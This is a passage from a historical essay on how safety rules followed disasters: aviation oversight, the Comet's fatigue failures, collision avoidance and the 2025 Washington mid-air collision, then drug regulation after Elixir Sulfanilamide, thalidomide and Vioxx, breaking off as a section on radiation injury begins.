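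This left one department promoting flying, running the navigation aids and investigating crashes. In May 1935 an airliner low on fuel crashed in bad weather in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created a separate authority with an independent Air Safety Board, but President Roosevelt abolished the board two years later and gave its work to a body that also wrote the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave safety rulemaking and control of airspace to the new FAA and kept accident investigation outside it. Since 1967 American crashes have been investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but cannot order them.

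| Milestone | Date | Years from 1908 |
|---|---|---|
| First binding rule, in one state (Connecticut) | 1911 | 3 |
| First national binding rule | 1926 | 18 |
| One agency for safety rules and airspace | 1958 | 50 |
| Mature practice | about 1976 | 68 |

The table omits the first effective measure because no federal official had a duty to investigate civil crashes before 1926, so there is no reliable earlier rate to compare with later ones. The last row is a judgement. By 1976 the United States had design rules, inspectors, independent investigators and a system for collecting reports of near misses, but passengers still faced a risk that would now seem appalling.

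### Metal fatigue and the Comet

These dates describe the industry as a whole, but engineers deal with one hazard at a time. One such hazard is metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks in metal under repeated loads, even when no single load is close to breaking it. Railway engineers had known of it since the 1840s, but in 1945 a fatigue crack in a wing brought down an Australian airliner and killed ten people.

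The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, went into service on 2 May 1952. Its cabin, like a boiler, was a thin metal cylinder with higher pressure inside than out. Unlike a boiler, which stays under pressure for long periods, the cabin was pressurized and depressurized on every flight.

The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes how De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin. British rules required a test at 1.33 times the working pressure, P, which was about 8.25 pounds per square inch. De Havilland tested to 2P, pressurising a prototype fuselage about 30 times to between P and 2P and another 2,000 times to slightly over P. In the summer of 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers, regulators began to ask for fatigue tests on pressurised cabins. The company took the same fuselage and cycled it between zero and P until it cracked at the corner of a squarish window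 after 16,000 cycles. This looked reassuring because the Comet's intended life was 10,000 flights.

It was badly misleading because the earlier test had strengthened the prototype in the same spot where the passenger aircraft were weak. Stress concentrates at sharp corners, and at 2P the metal there had stretched permanently. This stretching, called cold-working, makes metal slower to crack under later, smaller loads.

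On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline withdrew the fleet while de Havilland modified everything its engineers thought might have failed, including the wings, controls and engines. They did not suspect fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people, and the British authorities grounded the type. (A third had crashed near Calcutta in May 1953 with 43 aboard. The official cause of that crash is still a thunderstorm.)

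Investigators at Farnborough, the government's aircraft research centre, put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. They used water, as the steamboat inspectors had, so that a failure would not be explosive. The cabin split at the corner of a window. Salvage crews then worked out where the matching piece of the Elba aircraft should lie, found it within hours, and saw the marks of fatigue.

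| Fuselage | Tested to 2P first? | Pressure cycles before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Yes | 16,000 |
| Farnborough tank | No | 3,060 |
| Elba | No | 1,290 |
| Naples | No | 900 |

A British rule of 1948 already required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote", but it did not specify how a manufacturer should show this for a pressurised cabin. The steamboat Act of 1838 had a similar gap, since it required inspections but set no criteria for them. In July 1956 Britain required a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin that had not been used for earlier strength tests.

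Designers changed their approach as well. The Comet was a "safe-life" design, in which engineers calculate how long a part will last and replace or repair it before then. Boeing and others built "fail-safe" aircraft, with spare load paths and barriers to stop a crack from spreading. Fail-safe design was not enough, because a spare load path helps only if someone notices that the first one has broken. In 1977 a Boeing 707 lost half its tailplane to fatigue while landing. The following year the FAA adopted "damage tolerance", under which engineers assume that cracks exist, calculate how fast they grow, and schedule inspections to find them in time.

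The hazard in pressurised cabins became evident in 1953–1954, between the first demands for fatigue tests and the Elba crash. A rule that would have exposed the Comet's weakness followed two to three years later. This was quick because the fleet was small and grounded, the wreckage was within reach, and a single experiment could reproduce the failure in weeks. For fatigue in airliners generally, the lag from the Australian crash to damage tolerance was 33 years. Even after that, in 1988, an 18-foot section of cabin tore off an ageing Boeing 737 over Hawaii because inspectors had missed the cracks.

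### Mid-air collision

Collisions between aircraft were much harder to prevent. On 30 June 1956 a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying where controllers did not keep aircraft apart, so the pilots had to watch for other planes themselves. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry-backed research group, clouds had shortened the time the crews had to see each other, and the crews may have been giving passengers a view of the canyon. The crash led directly to the 1958 Act and to more radar. But ground radar helps only if a controller notices the conflict and tells the pilots, so engineers also wanted a warning device in the cockpit.

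Such a device has to find the other aircraft, predict whether the two will collide, and suggest an escape that the other pilot won't also choose. Early attempts in the late 1950s and 1960s were impractical, according to FAA (2012) slides for pilots. The breakthrough in the mid-1970s was to use the transponder, which most large aircraft already carried. A transponder is a radio that answers ground radar with the aircraft's identity and, usually, its height. An aircraft that sends the same signals as the radar can work out another's distance from the delay in the reply.

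The basic calculation is then simple:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 960 knots, so when they are 8 nautical miles apart, they are 30 seconds from colliding. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, first announces nearby traffic. If the time to collision keeps shrinking, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

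Midair collisions kept killing people while engineers worked on collision avoidance. A 1978 collision over San Diego killed 144 people. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* describes a clear morning with 10 miles of visibility. On 31 August 1986, an Aeromexico DC-9 and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing 82 people, some of them on the ground. The next year, Congress ordered airlines to fit TCAS. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009), the requirement took full effect on 30 December 1993 for airliners with more than 30 passenger seats.

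The mandate came 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision, and about 50 years after the fatal collisions of the 1940s. For perhaps the first 20 of those 37 years, regulators had no workable device to require. The rest of the time went to developing, testing and installing the equipment, and the Cerritos collision seems to have shortened that stage.

TCAS probably worked. For the next 31 years, no American airliner large enough to be covered by the mandate was in a fatal mid-air collision in the United States. Better radar and stricter airspace rules also helped. The danger lasted longer in other countries. India had no such mandate in 1996, when two large aircraft collided over Charkhi Dadri, killing 349 people. TCAS also had flaws. In 2002 two jets collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed a controller who contradicted it. The version that Lincoln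 Laboratory evaluated seven years later corrected how TCAS reverses an instruction that isn't working.

### Learning without a crash

The aviation industry learned from the Comet and Cerritos accidents only after people had died. In the 1970s it also began to collect warnings from near misses. On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. The pilots had told United, which had warned its own crews, but nobody had warned the other airlines.

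In 1976 the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to close this gap. Pilots and controllers send in accounts of their own errors and near misses. NASA runs the system, because few pilots would confess to the agency that can take away their licences. NASA removes the names, and a person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty. Steamboat inspectors had no such system, so they knew which boilers had burst but not how many had come close.

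Crew training also changed in response to a pattern that investigators kept finding. In December 1978 a United DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, until the fuel ran out. Ten people died. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not warn the captain forcefully enough. After a NASA workshop in 1979, airlines began teaching junior crew to challenge a captain and captains to listen. This training is now standard, but it spread alongside better equipment, so it is difficult to tell how many lives it has saved.

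### How far the risk fell, and why

The best long series of death rates is by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in the *Journal of Air Transport Management* in 2024. They calculate the risk of death per boarding on scheduled passenger flights worldwide. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* summarises their results.

| Years | One passenger death per |
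|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, halving about every nine years. Airlines now carry roughly 5 billion passengers a year. At the 1968–1977 death rate, more than 14,000 of them would die each year, compared with about 365 at the 2018–2022 rate. The two worst crashes of 2025, at Ahmedabad in India and at Washington, killed 289 passengers in total, but they alone do not show that the trend has reversed.

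The series measures the fall but not how much each cause contributed to it. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced, but they had taken over most long routes before the series begins, so they explain more of the earlier progress than of this fall. Better navigation, warning devices, maintenance and training contributed more to the later gains. The effects of rules and technology are hard to separate here. TCAS, for example, requires modern electronics, but many aircraft might not have carried it without a law.

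Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much oversight matters. Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the least safe group of countries were more than 30 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest, a gap nearly as large as the whole improvement since the 1970s. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same types of aircraft, so better aircraft can't explain the whole gap. Some of it must come from inspection, training and enforcement, but safer countries are also richer, with newer fleets and better airports. A reasonable interpretation is that technology made most of the worldwide improvement possible, and good oversight determined how much a country's passengers benefited from it.

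### Washington, January 2025

The United States went almost 16 years without a major airline crash after February 2009. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac with a ceiling of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the river's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane approaching runway 33, a gap that the NTSB (2025) called "an intolerable risk". The collision happened at about 278 feet, above the ceiling, but even a helicopter pilot who obeyed the limit could come dangerously close to a jet.

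There were many warnings. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial planes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times around the airport, as Michigan Public (2025) reported from the NTSB's analysis. That is 390 times a month, or once for every 62 of the airport's 944,179 commercial flights in the period. In 85 cases, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

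Controllers had also identified the exact place. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board chairwoman's testimony to Congress, describes a 2013 near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area. It prompted a group of the airport's controllers to propose moving or removing that stretch of Route 4, and they made further proposals in later years. Members recalled getting no explanation of why managers did not adopt them. The group then asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, saying that "hotspots" referred to places on the ground.

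Other parts of the learning system failed less visibly. FAA software flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none as a near mid-air collision. The FAA could not produce any record of the yearly route reviews that its own orders required. The NTSB's full report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), records that the Army's helicopter battalion had no hazard reports on file about the routes, and that the jet's operator, PSA Airlines, had not identified a raised risk of collision with helicopters. One reason is that TCAS, to avoid false alarms near airports, gives no instructions to climb or descend once a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, so the encounters closest to the runway left no such instructions in the airlines' data.

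Because of that limit, TCAS gave the jet's crew a "traffic" alert that night about 20 seconds before impact but no instruction to climb. The controller also heard an automatic alert, but such alerts were so common that one was audible during 18 of the tower's transmissions in the previous half hour. The main safeguard was still pilots watching for other aircraft, which had failed over the Grand Canyon. The helicopter's crew had said they could see the jet and would stay clear of it. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

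The NTSB's probable causes included the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the data or act on recommendations. The figures look more decisive in hindsight than they were at the time, because the FAA had no agreed definition of "too close" and officials could not easily tell whether 390 encounters a month was unusual for a busy airport. But controllers had recognized the danger without a count. The FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the crash and about 12 years after the near miss that first led controllers to suggest removing it.

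A technical remedy has also been slow. Since 2020, aircraft in busy American airspace have had to broadcast their position, with exemptions for some military flights. But they need not carry ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them to the pilot. The NTSB has recommended requiring it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In November 2024, two months before the crash, the FAA told the board that its existing requirements were adequate. The NTSB's simulations suggest that a system using ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and indicated where to look.

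On 7 December 2026 congressional leaders announced a compromise bill that would make the equipment compulsory in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that a vote was likely that week. Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026) gives the deadline for fitting it as 2031, 23 years after the NTSB first asked for it.

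## Medicines: from Elixir Sulfanilamide to the laws after thalidomide

Harm from a medicine is harder to recognise than a plane crash, because most people who take medicines are already ill and some would have got worse anyway. Investigating failures after they happen, which worked fairly well in aviation, is therefore a poor way to find dangerous drugs. Governments came to rely instead on requiring companies to test a drug and show officials the results before selling it. The United States introduced this requirement in 1938 and greatly strengthened it in 1962. Both laws followed a disaster, and both times a reform bill was already before Congress.

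### The elixir of 1937

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs to cure bacterial infections, and by 1937 American doctors were using it safely as tablets and powder. That June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. Harold Watkins, the company's chief chemist, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. As Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and in September the company sent out 633 shipments.

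Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. A few animal tests would have shown this, and so would a search of the medical journals, several of which had already published reports that the chemical was toxic. But no American law required companies to do either. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt with adulterated and mislabelled products, so a company could legally sell a lethal medicine if the label was accurate.

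On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. Three days later a New York doctor alerted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that enforced the 1906 Act. Massengill had already telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, but had not mentioned that it could kill. The FDA made the company send a blunter message and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to tracking down the product.

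The inspectors had poor records to work from. They went through 20,000 sales slips at one business. A woman in East St Louis told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle. He asked how, and found it unbroken in the alley where she had thrown it. A doctor in South Carolina said none of his patients had died. An inspector found some of the elixir on a fresh grave, where the family had left the dead man's medicines, and learned that four of the doctor's patients had died.

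The inspectors recovered all but 47 pints of the 240 gallons. Those 47 pints killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. At that rate, the whole batch would have killed more than 4,000. The FDA could legally seize the drug only because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none. The agency could not have seized it if Massengill had called it a "solution".

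### A bill that had waited since 1933

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports from Tulsa. Congress had taken 22 years to pass a steamboat law after the first deadly boiler explosion, but it could move much faster this time because most of the text already existed. Cavers, a lawyer who had helped to draft the original bill, dates it to 12 June 1933 in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

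FDA officials knew by then where the 1906 Act failed. One of their examples was Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy made partly from horsetail weed. The law allowed them to stop a false claim of a cure only if the seller intended to defraud. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes the court case, in which the seller presented letters from grateful customers and the government matched some of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

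Even so, the bill was stuck for more than four years. Food, drug and cosmetic companies opposed it. Newspapers, which stood to lose advertising, barely reported it. Cavers found only one front-page mention in the *New York Times* over the five years, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate gallery. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied for control of drug advertising and won it. Apple growers held out longest. They objected to government limits on insecticide residue on fruit and wanted the courts to be able to overturn them.

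The bill would probably not have prevented the poisoning. Its earlier versions let officials seize a dangerous drug once it was on the market, but did not require proof of safety beforehand. The drafters had avoided a general licensing system because they were revising the existing law and working within its machinery. Cavers thought anything more ambitious would have failed politically, and doubted the science was ready for it. After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland, a physician who had sponsored the bill from the start, introduced a separate measure on new drugs. The Senate passed it without debate, and a House committee wrote a similar clause into the main bill. This clause, prompted by the disaster, was the most important provision of an Act that otherwise came almost entirely from five years of drafting and bargaining.

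Under the new clause, a company had to send the FDA its evidence that a drug was safe. It could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended its review to as long as 180 days. Many other countries later adopted some form of review before sale, but poisonings with diethylene glycol have continued, as Aronson notes in *When I use a word . . . Medicines regulation*. In 2022 health officials linked contaminated syrups to the deaths of at least 66 children in the Gambia.

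### Thalidomide, 1957 to 1961

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. West Germany then had the world's second-largest drug industry and no effective drug law, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Customers could buy thalidomide without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies eventually sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. Laboratory animals survived enormous doses, and salesmen often said that nobody could commit suicide with it.

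The first published warnings about thalidomide concerned its effect on the nerves. On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a British doctor whose patients had taken the drug for between eight months and two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* lists their symptoms as tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold extremities, leg cramps and sometimes unsteadiness. Doctors in West Germany had noticed the same effect earlier.

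By then, hospitals in several countries were seeing babies with phocomelia, a very rare condition in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* describes how people suspected heredity, pollution and nuclear tests. Thalidomide was hard to identify as the cause because it left the mother unharmed and months passed between taking the drug and the birth. It also damaged the limbs only if she took it between about the 35th and 49th days of pregnancy, so many women who took it at other times had healthy babies.

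One German doctor, H. Weicker, came close to identifying the cause but was misled. Weicker wrote to medical centres in the United States to ask whether they were seeing the same deformities, and only one, in Cincinnati, reported any. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale across the country, so the lack of cases elsewhere seemed to rule it out. In fact no American pharmacy sold it, and Merrell, the company trying to bring it to the American market, was based in Cincinnati.

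In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician and geneticist in Hamburg, told a meeting of German paediatricians that he suspected a drug was causing deformities in babies. A Sunday newspaper reported his suspicion, and Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide within days. William McBride, an Australian doctor, independently linked the drug to deformities in a letter to *The Lancet* that December. Serious deformities normally appeared in about 1.5% of babies, but McBride had seen them in nearly 20% of those whose mothers had taken thalidomide, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. The drug had by then injured some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, besides many who died in the womb.

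Thalidomide's risk of birth defects became evident only in 1961, because children had been injured before anyone could identify the cause. The response after that was very quick. Most of the harm occurred in the preceding four years, when nobody was systematically comparing what mothers had taken with their babies' condition at birth.

### Fourteen months at the FDA

In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. In recollections that the FDA published, Kelsey said her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and a sleeping pill looked easy to review.

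The FDA had 60 days to object. Kelsey and her two fellow reviewers all found problems. The chemist, who could read German, caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist asked whether animals survived large doses only because they absorbed so little of the drug. Kelsey thought that many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. On 10 November, just before the deadline, she wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete, which started another 60-day period. As Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains, her letter neither refused nor approved the application. Merrell sent more material, and the FDA again found it inadequate.

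Early in 1961 Kelsey came across Florence's letter, which had arrived late because of a mail strike. Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, had also seen it but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls. In May Kelsey wrote to Murray that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage and not disclosed it openly. Murray telephoned Kelsey's superior and called her letter "somewhat libelous", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

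The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might injure a fetus. FDA paediatricians had recently become concerned about several other drugs that newborns could not break down. Kelsey was not thinking of missing limbs. Merrell, which had studied the drug only in women in late pregnancy, offered to print a warning on the label. The company was still pressing for approval, partly to catch the Christmas season for sedatives, when the news came from Germany.

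The 1938 Act was arguably the first effective measure for American medicines, although nobody was recording drug injuries per dose. The FDA traced 17 births affected by thalidomide in the United States, which had more than three times West Germany's population. But the law depended on a sceptical reviewer. Canada also reviewed new drugs before sale, yet it let thalidomide onto the market in 1961 and did not withdraw it until March 1962.

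The Act also hardly restricted drugs that a company was still testing, and Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors. Salesmen told many of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. After the German withdrawal, Merrell first warned only the 30 or 40 investigators named in its application. The FDA did not ask for the full list until April 1962, after Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins, came back from Germany with photographs of the children. On 20 July, almost eight months after telling the FDA about the withdrawal, Merrell reported that its recall was complete. In about ten of the 17 births, the drug came from these trial supplies, and in the others the mother had obtained it abroad.

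### A bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He thought that patients were paying too much for drugs and that extravagant advertising misled them, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The hearings also examined the quality of the evidence behind the advertisements. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, later recalled that pharmacologists explained to the senators how a well-controlled study differed from the typical company study.

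Kefauver's bill was meant to lower drug prices, but it didn't have the votes to pass. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. The FDA drafted new safety provisions, Kefauver added them to the bill, and Congress passed it unanimously in October. *Orphans in the Market* notes that most of the provisions to increase price competition were gone by then.

The 1962 law is best known for requiring companies to prove that a drug works, but that requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which did put people to sleep. The 1938 Act had already kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies. The proposal to require proof of efficacy came from the earlier hearings. The thalidomide disaster persuaded Congress to pass the law and to tighten the rules on drugs that were still being tested. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added one of these rules at the last minute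 after learning that many patients had not known they were taking an experimental drug.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic". The phrase describes the timing of the votes better than the content of the laws. Officials had worked on the 1938 law for four years before the elixir, and senators had been hearing evidence relevant to the 1962 law for almost two years when Lenz linked thalidomide to birth defects.

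### What changed in the testing of drugs

The 1962 amendments required "adequate and well-controlled" studies as proof that a drug worked. A controlled trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not, so that researchers can tell the drug's effect from recoveries that would have happened anyway. The fairest way to form the groups is to assign patients at random. Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician, did this just after the Second World War in a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. As Junod explains, Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, which made random selection acceptable. The method was about 15 years old when Congress demanded controlled studies, but according to Temple in Quality Digest's *The Advancement of Controlled Clinical Trials* (2008), most researchers in 1962 did not know how to run such trials. The FDA set out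 detailed standards in 1970.

Congress also stopped treating the FDA's silence as approval, so a company now had to wait for the agency to approve a drug before selling it, however long that took. According to *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, a company also had to send the FDA the drug's composition, the animal results and a plan for the trials, and then wait 30 days, before giving a new drug to people. Merrell could not have handed out thalidomide so freely under these rules, most of which the FDA issued in 1963.

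The law required doctors to get informed consent from patients in trials, unless the doctors judged this impractical or against the patient's interests. The FDA narrowed the exception in 1966 and issued full rules in 1981.

Testing drugs for birth defects was technically difficult. Thalidomide causes them in some breeds of rabbit but not in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so it might have passed if the rules had required tests only on pregnant rodents. FDA guidelines of 1966 called for tests at each stage of reproduction, and regulators came to expect results from both rodents and a second species, usually rabbits.

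The last task was to review the drugs that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. The National Academy of Sciences began assessing more than 3,400 of them in 1966. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products, about three in ten, ineffective for their stated uses. Companies could ask for hearings and keep selling their products in the meantime. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists final decisions as recent as April 2022, when a few cases were still open.

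| Change | First rule or guideline | Normal practice by | Years from 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA must approve a drug before sale | 1962 | 1963 | 2 |
| Animal tests for birth defects | 1966 | late 1960s | about 7 |
| Controlled trials as proof of efficacy | 1962 | 1970 | 9 |
| Informed consent in trials | 1962 | 1981 | 20 |
| Efficacy review of older drugs | 1962 | 1984, for most | 23 |

Each year in the third column is a judgement about when detailed rules were in place or most of the work was finished. Some companies and doctors still fell short after that. The fastest change needed only a new legal default, while controlled trials took longer because thousands of people had to learn a skill.

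If testing drugs before sale became mature practice in 1970, the safety lag after the elixir of 1937 was 33 years. The first binding rule on such testing came one year after the elixir. A stricter count would start a few years before 1937 with dinitrophenol, a slimming drug that had already killed some users and blinded others.

### One disaster, four timetables

Other governments learned of the danger from thalidomide in the same weeks, but took very different times to require approval before sale.

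| Rule requiring approval before sale | Passed | Years from 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Kefauver-Harris amendments | 1962 | 1 |
| European Economic Community, Directive 65/65 | 1965 | 4 |
| Britain, Medicines Act | 1968 | 7 |
| West Germany, new Medicines Act | 1976 | 15 |

The figure for Britain makes its response look slower than it was. In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, and from January 1964 companies agreed not to sell or test a new drug without its approval. That year the committee also sent doctors prepaid yellow cards for reporting suspected side effects. The Yellow Card scheme was cheap, needed no Act of Parliament, and addressed the failure of 1957–1961, when nobody was collecting doctors' suspicions in one place. Compulsory licensing under the 1968 Act did not begin until 1971, when the voluntary system had already been working for seven years.

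The European directive required the Community's six members, which included West Germany but not yet Britain, to make approval compulsory before a medicine could be sold. Companies would have to submit evidence of quality, safety and efficacy.

West Germany had by far the most victims and was the slowest to reform its drug law. Its parliament had passed the first national drug law in 1961, a few months before Lenz spoke. That law made companies register their products but not prove that they worked, and later amendments added only limited testing requirements. Parliament passed a law demanding full proof in 1976, and it took effect in 1978, 17 years after thalidomide was withdrawn. The *Duogynon* article describes a government that was friendly to the industry and held doctors in high regard. The timing of the first law may also have mattered, because German legislators had just finished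 a bill and had less reason to start again, whereas American reformers still had an unfinished one to strengthen when the news broke.

### The price of caution

Strict approval can also kill people by keeping good drugs from patients who need them. These victims are hard to see because nobody can say which patients a missing drug would have saved. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman made the first influential attempt to measure this harm. About 40 new drugs a year had reached the American market before the 1962 amendments, and about 16 a year did so afterwards. His statistical model, fitted to the earlier years, predicted that introductions would have stayed near the old level without the amendments. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones.

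William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain over the decade from 1962 and popularised the term "drug lag". Nearly four times as many new drugs were on sale only in Britain as only in the United States. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy text, uses comparisons like these to argue that the FDA does more harm than good. It also points out that doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has never reviewed, and treats this practice as a test of what medicine would be like with less regulation.

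Critics have a strong reply to Peltzman's figures. Introductions of new drugs had been falling since the late 1950s, and they fell in other countries too. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas reported in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, American rules roughly halved the productivity of research, which is a heavy loss but much smaller than the whole decline. Some of the missing drugs would also have been useless, to judge by the older products that the FDA later found ineffective. *Need for NAMs* also notes that some researchers argue that demanding rules make companies choose their candidates more carefully.

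One of Wardell's own examples shows both the benefit and the harm of slow approval. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors had meanwhile found that it could scar the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker ended general sales in 1975. Safer drugs of the same type turned out to prevent deaths after heart attacks, but the United States did not approve one for that purpose until 1981.

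Later evidence suggests that slow processing of applications caused a good part of the lag. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to meet review deadlines. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one, and companies still had to prove safety and efficacy. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had cut at most 56,000 years. But that same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. Regulators have also added faster routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products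 approved between 1980 and 2022 had used a special designation or an expedited pathway.

Wardell was right that people died because of the delay. But the fees of the 1990s shortened it while drugs still needed approval before sale, which weakens the case that patients would be better off without that requirement.

### Harms that trials miss

Even a careful trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug injures one patient in every 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people contains no injury at all is

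(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

Doctors' reports can reveal such an injury after approval if it is unusual enough to raise suspicion. They work much less well when a drug causes more cases of a common illness, because a doctor who sees another heart attack has no reason to suspect the drug.

Vioxx, a painkiller that the American company Merck began selling in 1999, was a case of this second kind. In a 2000 trial, patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and nobody could rule this out because the trial had no placebo group. In 2004, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel happened to provide the answer. After 18 months, patients on Vioxx were having about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. David Graham,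 an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Before 2007, the FDA could ask for further studies after approving a drug, but it usually could not compel a company to do them. That year Congress gave it power to order studies and label changes. Congress also told the agency to build, by 2012, a system for searching the medical records of 100 million patients, so it could look for extra heart attacks without waiting for doctors to suspect a drug. The FDA started a pilot in 2009 and launched the full system, Sentinel, in 2016. That was 16 years after a Vioxx trial first gave cause for alarm.

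## X-rays and radium: when the harm comes years after the exposure

Cancers caused by radiation are hard to trace to it because many people get cancer anyway, just as the heart attacks caused by Vioxx were hard to trace to the drug. The cancers also take years or decades to appear. Wilhelm Röntgen, a German physicist, discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months people who worked with them had burns. Advisers on radiation safety did not accept until 1949 that a dose too small to burn anyone might still cause cancer.

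### Two kinds of injury

X-rays and the rays from radium can knock electrons out of atoms and so break up molecules in living cells. A large dose kills so many cells that the tissue fails. The skin reddens after some days, and ulcers may follow. Burns occur only above a certain dose, and they get worse as the dose increases.

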